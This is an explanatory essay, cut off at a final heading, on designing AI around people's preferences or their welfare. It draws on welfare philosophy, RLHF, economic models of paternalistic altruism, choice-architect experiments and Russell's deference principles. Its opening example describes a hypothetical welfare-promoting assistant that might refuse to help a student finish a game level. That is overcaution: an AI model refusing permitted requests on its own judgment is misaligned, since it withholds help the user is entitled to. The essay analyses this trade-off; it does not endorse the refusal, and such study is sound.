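# Caring about people's preferences and caring about their welfare in the design of AI

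## What separates a person's preferences from their welfare

Designers who want an artificial intelligence (AI) to benefit people have to decide whether it should aim at their preferences, meaning what they want, or at their welfare (also called wellbeing), meaning how well their lives go for them. For most requests, the two aims lead to the same act. The aims conflict when people are mistaken or tempted, when they have resigned themselves to bad circumstances, or when the AI itself has influenced what they want. Economists encountered this problem when they tried to describe people who care about one another, and philosophers have argued since Plato about whether a good life is anything more than getting what one wants.

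Suppose a student is still playing a video game at 1 a.m., with an exam at 9. She asks an AI assistant to help her finish the last level before bed. She thinks it will take twenty minutes, but most players need three hours.

A request-following assistant explains how to beat the level. An informed-preference assistant acts on what she would want if she knew the facts and thought clearly. It tells her about the three hours, guesses that she would now rather stop, and shows her how to save the game. A welfare-promoting assistant weighs the exam and the lost sleep against the fun and urges her to go to bed. It might refuse to help with the level.

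In this case, only the request-following assistant keeps her at the screen. But suppose she already knew about the three hours, has thought hard about the exam, and would still rather finish. Then the informed-preference assistant helps her, but the welfare-promoting assistant doesn't if it judges that she is making her life worse. For similar reasons, Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, treats a person's intentions, preferences and wellbeing as separate targets for AI.

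### Stated, revealed and informed preferences

A stated preference is what a person says they want, including a direct request. A revealed preference is what a person's choices imply that they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives the simplest rule for this inference: if someone picks X from options that include Y, then X is at least as good as Y for that person. An informed preference is what the person would want with full relevant information and sound reasoning. Nobody can observe it directly, so a helper has to infer it from what the person says and does.

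Choices are a less reliable guide to preferences than the rule suggests. The same entry describes a guest who stays at a friend's house for tea rather than go home. On his next visit, the friend offers him tea or cocaine, and he goes home. According to the rule, he ranks tea and going home each at least as high as the other. But his choices are sensible, because he learned something about the house from the offer of cocaine.

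Other inconsistencies are harder to explain away. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) reports on four companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans. When employees had to sign up, between 25 and 43 per cent were in the plan six months after joining the company. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, the figure was between 86 and 96 per cent. Much of the difference probably comes from employees putting things off, so it is hard to treat either set of figures as a measure of what they wanted. Stated and revealed preferences also conflict. In the United States in 2000, 70 per cent of smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41 per cent had stopped for at least a day in the previous year but started again.

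Temptation can set a person's choices against each other even when she knows everything relevant. Beshears and colleagues show this with a small sum about an investment, and the numbers fit the student well. Say that stopping the game costs her 4 units of enjoyment at one o'clock and brings her 6 units of benefit the next day. In their model a person gives full weight to the present moment and a weight of β × δ^t to anything t periods ahead. Set β = 1/2 and δ = 1, so that everything later than now counts for half. In the afternoon both the cost and the benefit lie ahead:

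−(1/2 × 4) + (1/2 × 6) = +1

So she plans to stop. At one o'clock the cost is immediate:

−4 + (1/2 × 6) = −1

So she plays on, though she has learned nothing new since the afternoon. Her choices reveal two preferences, one in the afternoon and one at night, and someone who wants to serve "her preference" needs a further reason to favor either. There might be such a reason if being rational requires people to care equally about all parts of their lives, as the philosopher John Rawls thought. Others reply that a person is more like a succession of overlapping selves, and that it may be as rational to care less about a later self as to care less about somebody else.

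### Three theories of welfare

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) sorted accounts of welfare into hedonistic, desire-fulfilment and objective list theories, and philosophers still use his classification.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. The standard test of this view is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you the experiences you most enjoy, such as writing a great novel, for the rest of your life without your knowing you were on a machine. If only pleasure counts, you should plug in. Nozick thought this would be a big mistake, and many readers agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* warns against dismissing hedonism so quickly. It says a hedonist can explain the reaction away, because people who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it and so benefit from believing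 that novels and friendships matter for their own sake.

Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. She gets it if the thing happens, even if she doesn't feel satisfied. Desire theorists can therefore explain what the would-be novelist in the machine is missing, since she wanted to write a novel and has not written one. Rawls's grass-counter is a harder case for them. She is a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above everything to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. If this is her informed desire, a desire theorist who relies on informed desires has to say that counting grass is the best life for her. A hedonist would need to know whether she enjoys it before judging.

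On an objective list theory, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit suggests knowledge, the development of one's abilities and being a good parent as possible goods, and being deceived or losing one's liberty as possible evils. The theories disagree about someone who has no interest in knowledge and would take no pleasure in it. A list theorist can say that this person is missing something good, while hedonists and desire theorists see no loss. In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Heathwood (2014) finds the second verdict at least as plausible, because it is hard to believe that we benefit people by giving them things they neither want nor enjoy. Critics call list theories élitist for the same reason, though being élitist would not make a theory false.

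None of these theories determines what a helper should do. Someone could accept a demanding list of what is good for people and still reject all paternalism, which means overriding or steering people's choices for their own good. So the designer of the welfare-promoting assistant has to argue both that sleep is better for the student than the game and that this entitles the assistant to resist her request.

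### Why the distinction seems to vanish, and why it returns

If the desire theory is right, an AI that satisfies people's preferences promotes their welfare by definition. Economists came to roughly this view. In 1920 A. C. Pigou still held that welfare consists of states of consciousness, but he proposed to measure them indirectly, through people's desires and what they would pay to satisfy them. Later economists dropped the states of consciousness and judged welfare by desires alone. John Harsanyi wrote in 1977 that in judging what is good for someone "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences".

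Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes Harsanyi's claim from the weaker claim that preferences are evidence of welfare. The weaker claim holds only when people are trying to benefit themselves and are good judges of how to do it. Harsanyi's claim has to account for cases where either condition fails.

People's preferences can differ from their welfare partly because people make mistakes. Heathwood imagines a man who badly wants a slice of cherry pie and does not know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. A desire theorist can say that eating the pie is good in itself for him because he wants it so much, but bad for him overall because the illness afterwards frustrates many of his other desires. This reply defends the theory, but a helper who takes each request at face value could still harm the man, because his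 welfare depends on all his desires over time and the request expresses only one of them.

Many desire theorists prefer to count only informed preferences. The man would probably not want the pie if he knew about the allergy. This restriction might also help with an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a young monk who has lived in a monastery since early childhood chooses to stay because he has no conception of life outside as a cook or a gardener. If welfare is the satisfaction of informed preferences, the informed-preference assistant and the welfare-promoting assistant ought to treat the student identically, and only the request-follower would act differently. Idealised preferences have their own problems, but on Fumagalli's reading, most philosophers and welfare economists seriously doubt that satisfying whatever preferences people happen to have amounts to welfare.

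People also have preferences about things other than their own lives. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting him to recover. The stranger does recover, but Parfit never hears of it. If fulfilling any desire improves a person's life, the recovery made Parfit's life go better, which he finds implausible. He considers counting only desires about one's own life. Heathwood objects that this seems to exclude too much, since some people care about their team winning as intensely as about anything that happens to them, and a win does seem to benefit them. Heathwood instead counts a fulfilled desire only if the person is aware that it has been fulfilled. This implies that an affair does no harm to a spouse who never discovers it, which others refuse to accept.

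The need for some restriction creates a difficulty for Harsanyi's principle, whatever the right restriction is. People act on their concern for others, their views about justice and their loyalty to traditions. A notion of preference broad enough to explain their choices includes all of these motives, so it cannot also closely track their own welfare. Hausman and McPherson (2009) conclude in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* that welfare is not preference satisfaction. Fuller information would not remove the difference, since a user who asks an assistant to help her give away her savings may know exactly how much worse off this will leave her.

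Preferences also change. A man wants for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday, but when the day comes he dreads it. It seems better for him to stay on the ground, which suggests that past desires don't count. But if he would then spend years regretting that choice, perhaps he should have forced himself to jump. In a stranger case from Parfit, someone proposes to inject you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and you will always have a supply. Neither the desire nor the dose is pleasant or painful, though leaving the desire unmet for more than an hour would hurt. You would rather not be an addict, and you will always regret becoming one, but only mildly. If we judge your life by adding up your fulfilled and unfulfilled desires, weighted by strength, the injection improves it, because thousands of strong desires are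 fulfilled and only one or two weak ones are not.

Parfit rejects adding up satisfied desires and appeals instead to global preferences, which are preferences about one's life, or a part of it, as a whole. You would globally prefer not to be an addict, so on his view the drug does not make you better off. Heathwood raises the case of people who live in the moment and have no such preferences, but whose lives are surely not worthless. The drug example still exposes a serious weakness in counting satisfied desires, because anyone who can create easily satisfied desires can raise the total as far as they like.

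### Human ratings as a training target

Developers of AI are already choosing between preferences and welfare, whether or not they describe it that way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model produces several answers to the same prompt and a person marks which one is better. From many such comparisons the developers fit a reward function, a rule that scores answers with numbers, and then train the model to produce answers that score highly. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain, the method assumes that people choose in a roughly rational way, with some noise. In the usual model the probability of a choice is proportional to e^(kU), where U is the expected value of the option to the person and k is a measure of how consistently they pick the better one. For two answers A and B this gives:

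P(person picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(U(A) − U(B))))

With k = 1 and a lead of 2 points, A wins about 88 per cent of the time. Training works backwards, inferring the scores from the picks.

If raters prefer a guide to the last level over advice to go to bed, the guide gets the higher score. The comparison records a stated preference, often from someone other than the user, but not how the exam went. Developers can ask raters to judge what would be good for the user, and those instructions then bring in some view of welfare. But the comparisons alone cannot show where people have chosen badly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a person's choices are equally consistent with trying to get what they least want. Only an assumption about human rationality rules that out. Li writes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (2026) that most AI systems in large-scale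 use rest on the assumption that a system which matches people's preferences also matches their values.

Whether that bet is reasonable depends on several questions. When one person cares about another, how much should the other's own ranking count, and can anyone measure how much it does count? If a person is making a mistake, what could justify deferring to them or declining to defer, and is there a workable position in between? Would an AI that completely shared a user's goals still let the user overrule it? How much weight do preferences deserve if people formed them when they had few options? Which preferences should an AI serve if its actions can change them? The remaining questions are empirical: what users of current assistants prefer, whether what they prefer is good for them, and what developers tell the assistants to do about it.

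## How economists model and measure the two kinds of altruism

Some parents will pay a child's college fees but would never give the child the same sum to buy a new BMW, while other parents would. Economists describe these two kinds of parent with different utility functions, which assign higher numbers to outcomes the person ranks higher.

In 1974 Gary Becker modelled a parent who cares about her own consumption and about how well off her children are by their own ranking. In 1988 Robert Pollak proposed an extension. Solow, in *Paternalistic preferences, interpersonal transfers and reciprocity*, sets the two side by side. With a single child, Becker's parent has the function

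U_parent(C_parent, U_child(C_child))

and Pollak's parent has the function

U_parent(C_parent, C_child, U_child(C_child))

Here C is the list of goods each person consumes. In Becker's version, the child's goods affect the parent only through the child's own utility. If the child would rather have the car, the parent prefers that too. This is non-paternalistic altruism, which means valuing another person's situation exactly as that person ranks it. Pollak's parent also cares what the child wants, but C_child also appears separately in her utility function, so she can give a college education more weight than the child does. This is called paternalistic altruism, a slightly misleading name because a parent who offers to pay college fees has not overridden anyone's choice.

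### Cash or nicotine patches

Suppose a smoker would pay at most 10 dollars for a supply of nicotine patches that costs 30, and a donor can give him either the patches or 30 dollars in cash. If we measure the smoker's utility by what he would pay for things, the cash is worth 30 dollars to him and the patches are worth 10. He would not spend the cash on patches, since they cost 20 dollars more than they are worth to him.

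A non-paternalistic altruist compares 30 with 10 and gives cash. A paternalistic altruist adds something for the smoker's health. Call this extra weight w, in dollars, on top of whatever the smoker himself would pay:

cash: 30

patches: 10 + w

She gives patches if w is more than 20, which is the difference between their price and what the recipient would pay. At w = 15 she gives cash, although she cares more about his health than he does. Because the threshold depends on what the recipient would pay, the same donor can treat two smokers differently. With w = 25, she gives patches to the man who would pay 10 for them, and cash to a man who would pay only 3.

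The example assumes that the smoker can't resell the patches, and it also matters that he would not have bought them himself. Solow points out that if someone was going to buy a thing anyway, a gift of it frees up his money for something else, so he ends up with only a little more of it than he would have had without the gift. Paternalistic gifts therefore work best on people who don't much want the good or can't afford it, as children often can't.

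A third donor, with no extra concern for health, might give patches because she thinks the smoker underestimates how well they work and would pay 35 dollars for them if he knew. She is serving his informed preference. Someone who saw only the gift could not tell her from the paternalistic altruist, which makes the experiments on donors harder to interpret.

### A helper as a function of someone else's preferences

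Both utility functions describe one helper facing one recipient. *On pure altruism* (Dziewulski and Woźny, 2026) describes a helper by how she would respond to any recipient. It models her as a function A. If R is the recipient's ranking of the options, A(R) is the ranking she uses when she chooses for him.

The simplest case is the identity function, A(R) = R. Dziewulski and Woźny call this helper a conformist, because she adopts whatever ranking the recipient has. Their paternalist is a constant function, A(R) = D, where D is her own fixed ranking. She gives patches to every smoker, whatever he wants. They also call her egocentric, and the definition covers both a helper who worries about the smoker's lungs and one who owns shares in the patch company. The donor with w = 25 is neither a conformist nor a paternalist in this sense, because she has a view about health but also responds to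 how much the smoker dislikes patches.

Dziewulski and Woźny define an altruist using the helper's core preferences, which are the ones she follows when the recipient is indifferent. An altruist is a helper whose choices are at least as good for the recipient, by his own ranking, as those of a paternalist with the same core preferences. They prove that this definition is equivalent to the Pareto principle. If the recipient's ranking and the helper's core preferences agree that one option is at least as good as another, then the ranking she acts on agrees too. An altruist therefore goes against the recipient's ranking only when her core preferences conflict with it.

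This is a weak requirement. It doesn't settle whose preference should win when the helper and the recipient disagree, and even the paternalist meets it, since she also follows every preference they share. The comparison between helpers is more interesting. One helper is more altruistic than another if recipients prefer her choices, whatever their preferences and whatever the options. No helper is more altruistic than the conformist, but two different paternalists usually can't be ranked. If one always gives patches and the other always gives running shoes, some smokers will prefer the first and some the second.

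The framework also provides a test of a helper's behaviour. If an altruist gives patches to a man who would rather have cash, she must prefer patches to cash herself, so she should never refuse patches to someone who also prefers them. A helper who gives each man the opposite of what he asks for fails the test. Dziewulski and Woźny assume that the helper knows the recipient's ranking exactly and takes it as fixed, which is a large assumption if the helper is an AI that can change that ranking.

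They also give a warning about formulas like "10 + w". Suppose the helper gets 1 point if the smoker has patches and 0 points if he has cash, and adds the smoker's utility to her own points. The smoker prefers cash. We might record this by giving him a utility of 0 for cash and −1/2 for patches:

patches: 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, which is more than 0, so she gives patches

But we might equally well give him 0 for cash and −2 for patches:

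patches: 1 − 2 = −1, which is less than 0, so she gives cash

The smoker's preferences are the same in both cases, since all we know is that he ranks cash above patches. The helper's choice changed because we changed the units. The formula "the user's utility plus some weight on health" therefore doesn't fully specify a helper, because the weight has no meaning until the scale is fixed.

Dziewulski and Woźny mostly avoid the problem by working with rankings alone. When they need numbers, they often score each option by the share of options that the recipient ranks no higher than it. This gives a definite scale, but they accept that another scale could lead to different decisions. Dollars also give a definite scale, and the patches example works when measured in dollars. But dollars introduce their own bias, since a poor smoker may offer only 10 dollars for something he wants very badly.

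### Why the kind of altruism matters for public spending

A government considering a new crash barrier can ask people what they would pay to be safer and compare the total with the cost. People would also pay for other people's safety, and the total depends heavily on whether the government includes that amount. Bergstrom (2004), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, cites a survey by Viscusi, Magat and Forrest in Greensboro, North Carolina. On average, respondents said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves alone.

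Adding in what people would pay for each other's benefit can give the wrong answer, as Bergstrom shows with a small example. Alice and Bob can rent a larger apartment for an extra 250 dollars a month. It has a study that only Alice would use and a lounge that only Bob would use. Each would pay 100 dollars for their own room. Each also wants the other to be happy, and would pay 50 dollars for the other to have their room. The private values add up to 200 dollars, which is less than the extra rent. Including the altruistic values raises the total to 300 dollars, which makes the move look worthwhile.

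Suppose they do, and split the rent. Alice pays 125 dollars for a room worth 100 to her, so she loses 25. Bob loses 25 as well. Alice cares about Bob, and if she would pay 50 dollars for him to have a benefit worth 100, she values each dollar of his gains and losses at about 50 cents. Her total is:

−25 + (1/2 × −25) = −37.5

Both are worse off, and caring about each other makes their loss greater. The mistake was to count Alice's pleasure in Bob's lounge but not her regret that he has to pay for it.

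Now change the example so that the two rooms are safety features, such as a sprinkler over each person's bed, with the same numbers. Suppose also that Alice cares whether Bob is safe but not at all about how much money he has left. She pays 125 dollars, gets 100 dollars' worth of safety for herself and values Bob's safety at 50:

−125 + 100 + 50 = +25

The same goes for Bob. By their own lights both are better off, and the total of 300 dollars gave the right answer.

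Jones-Lee (1991), in *Altruism and the Value of Other People's Safety*, proved within a utilitarian framework that people's willingness to pay for others' safety should count in full if and only if they care about others' safety and nothing else that affects their welfare. Purely non-paternalistic altruism adds nothing to the value of safety, as Bergstrom had shown in 1982. Andersson and Lindberg (2009) note that Jones-Lee also found that nothing should be added for one purely paternalistic kind of altruism. The result therefore depends on whether people who want others to be safer also care about the money those others would give up, not simply on whether their altruism is paternalistic. When people care about both but more about safety, the right value lies between what people would pay for their own safety alone and that amount plus everything they would pay for others' safety. Long, in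 *Estimating an Altruism Adjusted Measure of the Value of a Statistical Life*, adds that if people care more about others' wealth than about their safety, leaving altruism out makes the value of a life too high.

Among non-paternalistic altruists, if a project's private benefits exceed its cost, some way of sharing the cost leaves everyone better off. But Bergstrom shows that a project whose private benefits are less than its cost can also leave everyone better off in their own judgment, because some people would gladly accept a loss so that someone they care about can gain. Comparing private benefits with cost is therefore a safe test for approving projects, but it will sometimes reject good ones.

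Oddly, a concern that ignores part of what others want can get more weight in the public accounts than one that respects all of it. Some economists have resisted this result. Michael Hanemann argued that valuing something for altruistic reasons is as legitimate as valuing it for any other. This seems right, but it doesn't justify the original calculation, because Alice's regret about Bob's rent is as legitimate as her pleasure in his lounge. A better objection is that the sprinkler calculation accepts Alice's safety-focused concern without question. Bob might reasonably ask why her wish for him to be safer than he would choose to be should count towards a bill he has to help pay.

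### Which kind of altruist people are

The patches example comes from an experiment in *Is Altruism Paternalistic?* (Jacobsson, Johannesson and Borgquist, 2007). Participants could donate to a smoker with diabetes who was willing to pay something for nicotine patches, but less than the market price. In one version, some participants could give only money and others only patches. Average donations were 40 per cent greater in the patches group. In another, each participant could give both, and more than 90 per cent of the donations were patches. Jacobsson and colleagues found the same pattern in three further experiments, in which they changed the framing, replaced money with food stamps, and replaced patches with exercise.

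The second version is more convincing. Dziewulski and Woźny warn that a larger gift doesn't necessarily come from a more altruistic giver, because the good a gift does depends on what the recipient wants. But a donor who can give either and cares only about the patient's own ranking has no reason to choose the patches.

A double-blind experiment on foreign aid used the same idea with much poorer recipients. Participants could send money or mosquito nets to an anonymous household in Zambia. The household was willing to pay something for a net, but less than its market price, so it would have preferred the money. The experimenters classed 65 per cent of participants as paternalistic donors and 15 per cent as purely altruistic.

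So when health is at stake, most donors in these experiments do not simply give people what they want. It is less clear why, because different motives can lead to the same gift. Donors who send nets may, like Pollak's parent, give health more weight than the household does, which puts their own values in place of the recipient's. Or they may think the household doesn't know how well nets prevent malaria, and be trying to act on what it would want with better information. Donors who avoid cash may also worry about what the money would buy.

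### Who takes options away from other people

A gift of patches leaves the smoker free to do whatever he did before. Removing an option is more intrusive, and experimenters can set up the removal so that ignorance is not a likely motive. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, recruited 303 people in Cologne as "choice architects", who decided which options another participant, the chooser, could have. Each menu had three options. In one of them the chooser could take

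- nothing today and 15 euros in six months,
- 3 euros today and 10 euros in six months, or
- 5 euros today and 1 euro in six months.

Impatience was expensive, since the last option paid 6 euros in total and the first paid 15. The architect could remove any of the options but had to leave at least one. She could also write the chooser a message or mark an option as one she advised against, so she could give her opinion without removing anything. Her own pay did not depend on what she did. The chooser ranked all three options without knowing which were available, and received the highest-ranked one that remained. The architect could therefore change only what he received, and could not save him effort or spare him the struggle of resisting temptation.

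The architects removed the least patient option 32.7 per cent of the time, the middle one 11.6 per cent of the time and the most patient one 5.1 per cent of the time. About 45 per cent of them consistently required some minimum of patience, while 38.3 per cent never removed anything. When architects restricted the menu, they judged the smaller menu better for the chooser 65 per cent of the time and worse about 25 per cent of the time.

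Economists who defend this kind of restriction usually appeal to temptation. In the model that Beshears and colleagues use, a person gives extra weight to whatever happens now and would choose more patiently if everything lay in the future. Ambuehl and colleagues tested whether the architects had this in mind by delaying all the payments in some menus by a week, so that no option paid immediately. If the architects were protecting people from the temptation of immediate money, they should have removed fewer options from these menus. They removed slightly more, though the difference was not statistically significant. They seem to have disapproved of impatience itself.

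In one part of the experiment, architects learned whether the chooser described himself as patient or impatient, and whether he was happy with this or often regretted his decisions. They were stricter with impatient choosers who had regrets than with those who were content. Most of these architects are not paternalists in Dziewulski and Woźny's sense, because what they imposed depended in part on what the chooser wanted.

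When architects knew little about the chooser, the more patient ones set stricter limits. Among architects who ever restricted anything, the most patient set the maximum that a chooser could take today about 1 euro lower than the least patient did. The largest payment on offer today was between 4 and 6 euros, depending on the menu. Ambuehl and colleagues had measured the architects' own patience online several days earlier, with differently structured choices so that people would find it hard to match their answers. The results fit the explanation that architects want others to live up to the architects' own ideals. Ambuehl and colleagues also considered that architects who often give in to temptation might assume others do too and try to save them from the same mistakes, but then the impatient architects would have been stricter.

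The architects also wrongly believed that other people choose much as they do. Ambuehl and colleagues asked them to predict what choosers would take from an unrestricted menu and paid them for accuracy. Among those who ever restricted anything, the least patient architects expected choosers to take about 1.30 euros more today than the most patient ones expected. Patient architects thought that nearly everyone would choose patiently anyway, so they expected a strict limit to affect few people. In the most patient quarter, 29.5 per cent underestimated how many choosers their limits would constrain, compared with 9.0 per cent in the least patient quarter. A patient architect is therefore liable to interfere more than she means to, even if she is right about the value of patience.

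The participants were volunteers at a German laboratory, and the sums were small. But their decisions predicted their support for real policies, such as taxes on harmful goods in a neighbouring country. Lighter drinkers, for instance, were more in favour of raising alcohol taxes there.

In *Far from free*, Brütt and Ernst (2025) ran a version of the experiment with a representative US sample of 600 architects. They paired each architect with two choosers, one who shared most of the traits the architect considered central to her identity and one who shared few. Architects restricted both choosers about equally often, but for different reasons. Restrictions on the similar chooser more closely followed what architects believed that chooser wanted, while restrictions on the dissimilar chooser more closely followed the architects' own preferences. Architects were also less likely to judge that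 restricting the dissimilar chooser improved that chooser's welfare. These results are worrying because officials usually make rules for people they don't much resemble.

### Informing people or deciding for them

Ambuehl's architects usually had to guess what the chooser would want on reflection. *Free to Fail?* (Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues, 2023) removed the guesswork. In its two experiments, more than 14,000 Americans acted as "spectators", each making one decision about another person. This person was about to choose between a safe bonus of 4 dollars and a gamble with equal chances of paying 10 dollars or nothing. The person was going to take the gamble because they were mistaken about the odds. The spectator knew that the person would prefer the 4 dollars if they understood the odds.

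Some spectators could intervene only by taking away the choice and giving the person the safe 4 dollars. Others could intervene only by telling the person the true odds. Both interventions led to the same result, since the person would choose the 4 dollars once they knew the odds. In the first experiment, about a third of the spectators were willing to take away the choice, and about 86 per cent were willing to give the information. Whether the person had miscalculated the odds or had received false information about them made little difference. Republicans and others behaved very similarly.

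The low support for taking away the choice could have two sources. Some spectators might care about freedom, while others might think the gamble was the better option. The gamble does pay 5 dollars on average, after all. In their second experiment, Bartling and colleagues therefore added a group of spectators who had to pick one of the two bonuses for the person and could not leave the decision to them. About 70 per cent picked the safe one, in line with the person's informed preference. From this they estimate the following shares:

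| Type of spectator | Takes away the choice? | Gives information? | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about welfare, and judges it by the person's informed preference | Yes | Yes | 35.4% |
| Judges welfare in the same way, but won't restrict freedom | No | Yes | 34.4% |
| Cares only about welfare, and thinks the gamble is better for the person | No | No | 17.5% |

The second group are libertarian paternalists, who accept interventions for someone's own good only if the person remains free to choose. By these estimates, they are about a third of the population, enough to form a majority with the first group in favor of providing information and with the third group against taking away the choice.

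The spectators' preference for information is easy to understand, because information was certain to work. It is as if the assistant told the student still playing a video game at 1 a.m. that the level would take three hours, and she then always went to bed. Bartling and colleagues did not test what spectators would do if the person heard the odds and still gambled. The architects in Cologne were closer to that situation. They could advise the chooser as much as they liked and had no reason to think he misunderstood the payments, but many still removed the option they disapproved of.

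*Knowledge and Freedom* (Grossmann, 2024) varied how much the chooser knew. The chooser faced a lottery with an average payout of 16 euros and a safe payment of 15 euros, and an architect could let him choose or impose one of the two. Architects intervened over 60 per cent less often when the chooser knew the odds in full than when he did not. About 80 per cent of architects gave him information when they could. Some of the rest seem to have withheld it because they expected his mistake to lead him to the option they themselves preferred.

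Grossmann also estimates how much weight architects put on their own preferences. In his model, an architect scores an option z as

W(z) = φ × U(z) + (1 − φ) × V(z)

where U(z) is 1 if the architect prefers z and 0 if she does not, V(z) is 1 or 0 in the same way for the chooser's preference, and φ is a number between 0 and 1. A conformist has φ = 0 and a paternalist has φ = 1. Grossmann's estimate is about one-third. In this model an architect with φ = 1/3 who was certain what the chooser wanted would give it to him, since 2/3 is more than 1/3. She would follow her own taste only when she was unsure about his, or through carelessness.

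Real architects did not fit Dziewulski and Woźny's model neatly. Grossmann told some of them exactly what the chooser would want with full information, and they used this knowledge, but in a direct comparison he could not rule out that their own preferences mattered just as much. When the architect and the chooser both preferred the safe payment, the architect imposed it in 79.6 per cent of cases, but when both preferred the lottery, she imposed it in only 52.2 per cent. The altruist in Dziewulski and Woźny's model would never go against a preference that both parties share. Grossmann suggests that people may think it proper to impose some options on others, perhaps because nobody will regret them, even when they would choose differently for themselves. If so, an architect's own choices are an imperfect guide to the core preferences she applies to other people.

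### Predicting which life someone would prefer

Many of the mistakes in these experiments happen because people don't know what the other person wants and assume that person shares their own preferences. A language model might guess better, because it was trained on a great deal of text about what people want. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, tested this on choices with higher stakes than a few euros. They wrote 28 short life stories covering work, family, friendships, income and age at death, and randomly varied details such as income and longevity. About 3,000 Americans read pairs of stories and were asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, chose between the same pairs.

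The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. When two people read the same pair of stories, they picked the same life 61 per cent of the time, and the correlation between their choices was 0.22. The correlation between a person's choice and the model's was 0.33 when the model answered immediately and 0.36 when it reasoned first, which corresponds to agreement about two-thirds of the time.

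This is partly because people are inconsistent. When respondents saw the same pair again four weeks later, they chose the same life only 74 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.4 was much more consistent. After separating this noise from real differences in taste, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that 80 per cent of people truly prefer the same life in an average pair. They also estimate that the model identified the majority's preference in 86 per cent of pairs when it answered immediately and 92 per cent when it reasoned. A model that always identified the majority's preference would have reached a correlation of only 0.38 or 0.39, so GPT-5.4 was already close to the best result possible from knowing only what most people prefer.

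This is encouraging for an AI helper in one respect. Someone who assumes that others want what she wants, as many of the architects in Cologne did, in effect predicts their choices from her own, and the model's choices would have been more accurate. But the study did not ask anyone to predict another person's choice; respondents chose for themselves and knew nothing about one another. A friend or spouse trying to guess might do much better than a correlation of 0.22, and perhaps better than the model.

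The model was also less accurate about how much people care about particular things. When it answered immediately, it gave longevity about 45 per cent more weight relative to income than people did, though this difference could be due to chance. When it reasoned first, it gave longevity more than twice as much weight as people did, which is unlikely to be due to chance. A helper that relied on these reasoned choices would resemble Pollak's parent, giving a long life more weight than people themselves do, even though nobody had designed it to be paternalistic.

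A helper also has to serve a particular person. Abdel Haq and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then added the respondent's answers to eight questions about attitudes to things like money, risk and long life. Neither step noticeably improved its predictions. An assistant that has worked with someone for months would have far more information and might do better, but the study provides no evidence either way. With the information it had, GPT-5.4 could predict which life most Americans would choose, but that prediction was wrong for the one person in five who truly wanted the other life.

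## The case for an AI that defers to people's preferences

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants machines to do for each person what GPT-5.4 did for the average American: predict which life they would prefer. His is probably the best-known plan for an AI that serves preferences. In Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, it rests on three principles:

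- The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
- At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
- Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

### What a purely altruistic machine would do

Russell calls a machine that follows the first principle purely altruistic, because it gives no weight to anything except what people want. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave his robots a separate law requiring them to protect their own existence. Russell explains in an 80,000 Hours interview, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, that he doesn't need such a law, because a machine that serves people already has a reason to stay in working order, since it can't help anyone if it's broken.

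With a single user, this machine is Dziewulski and Woźny's conformist, except that it has to work out her ranking for itself.

An AI that defers to people's preferences considers more than their literal requests. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell points out that someone who asks for coffee would rather have it than not, but doesn't want the machine to empty her bank account or cross 300 miles of desert to get it. Each request is a small part of what he calls an "overall preference structure", and the machine should serve the whole structure. If a man asks a self-driving car to take him to the airport and then hears that his child is in the emergency room, he probably no longer wants to go to the airport.

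So Russell's machine is closer to the informed-preference assistant than to the request-following one. It would treat the student's request for help with the last level as evidence of what she wants, but it would also take into account that she wants to pass her exam.

Russell (2019) argues in *Provably Beneficial AI* that a machine can be useful even if it starts out knowing little about people's preferences. A request for coffee shows that coffee is worth more to the person than the machine would otherwise have assumed. The machine doesn't need to know the value of everything else as long as it leaves everything else alone. This is usually safe because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves. A vase in the middle of a table, for example, is probably there because somebody wants it there. Leaving things alone is less helpful when nobody chose them, as with a disease.

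### Whose values go into the machine

Nathan Gardels, the editor of the magazine *Noema*, argued that AI can't align with human values because people don't agree on a single conception of the good life. In *Human-Compatible AI*, he reports Russell's reply that nobody Russell knows in the field intends to install a single set of values. Russell thinks "putting in values" is exactly the mistake to avoid, because values are very hard to get right and getting them wrong could be catastrophic.

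Part of the disagreement is about the word "value". In ordinary speech, people's values are what they use to resolve moral dilemmas. Economists and computer scientists use the word for how desirable something is to someone, even something like a pizza. Russell means the technical sense, and he prefers the word "preferences" to avoid confusion. He wants machines to learn a separate model of each person's preferences and to treat the model's predictions as uncertain. That could mean billions of models, but he notes that Facebook already maintained more than two billion individual profiles.

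This is a good answer to the charge that Russell wants to impose his own idea of the good life, but it doesn't fully explain where the machine's values come from. Somebody still has to decide whose preferences count, how to combine them when they conflict, and whether to believe what the student says in the afternoon or at one in the morning. Personal models also may not be possible soon, since GPT-5.4 gained little from information about individual respondents.

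### Reasons to defer

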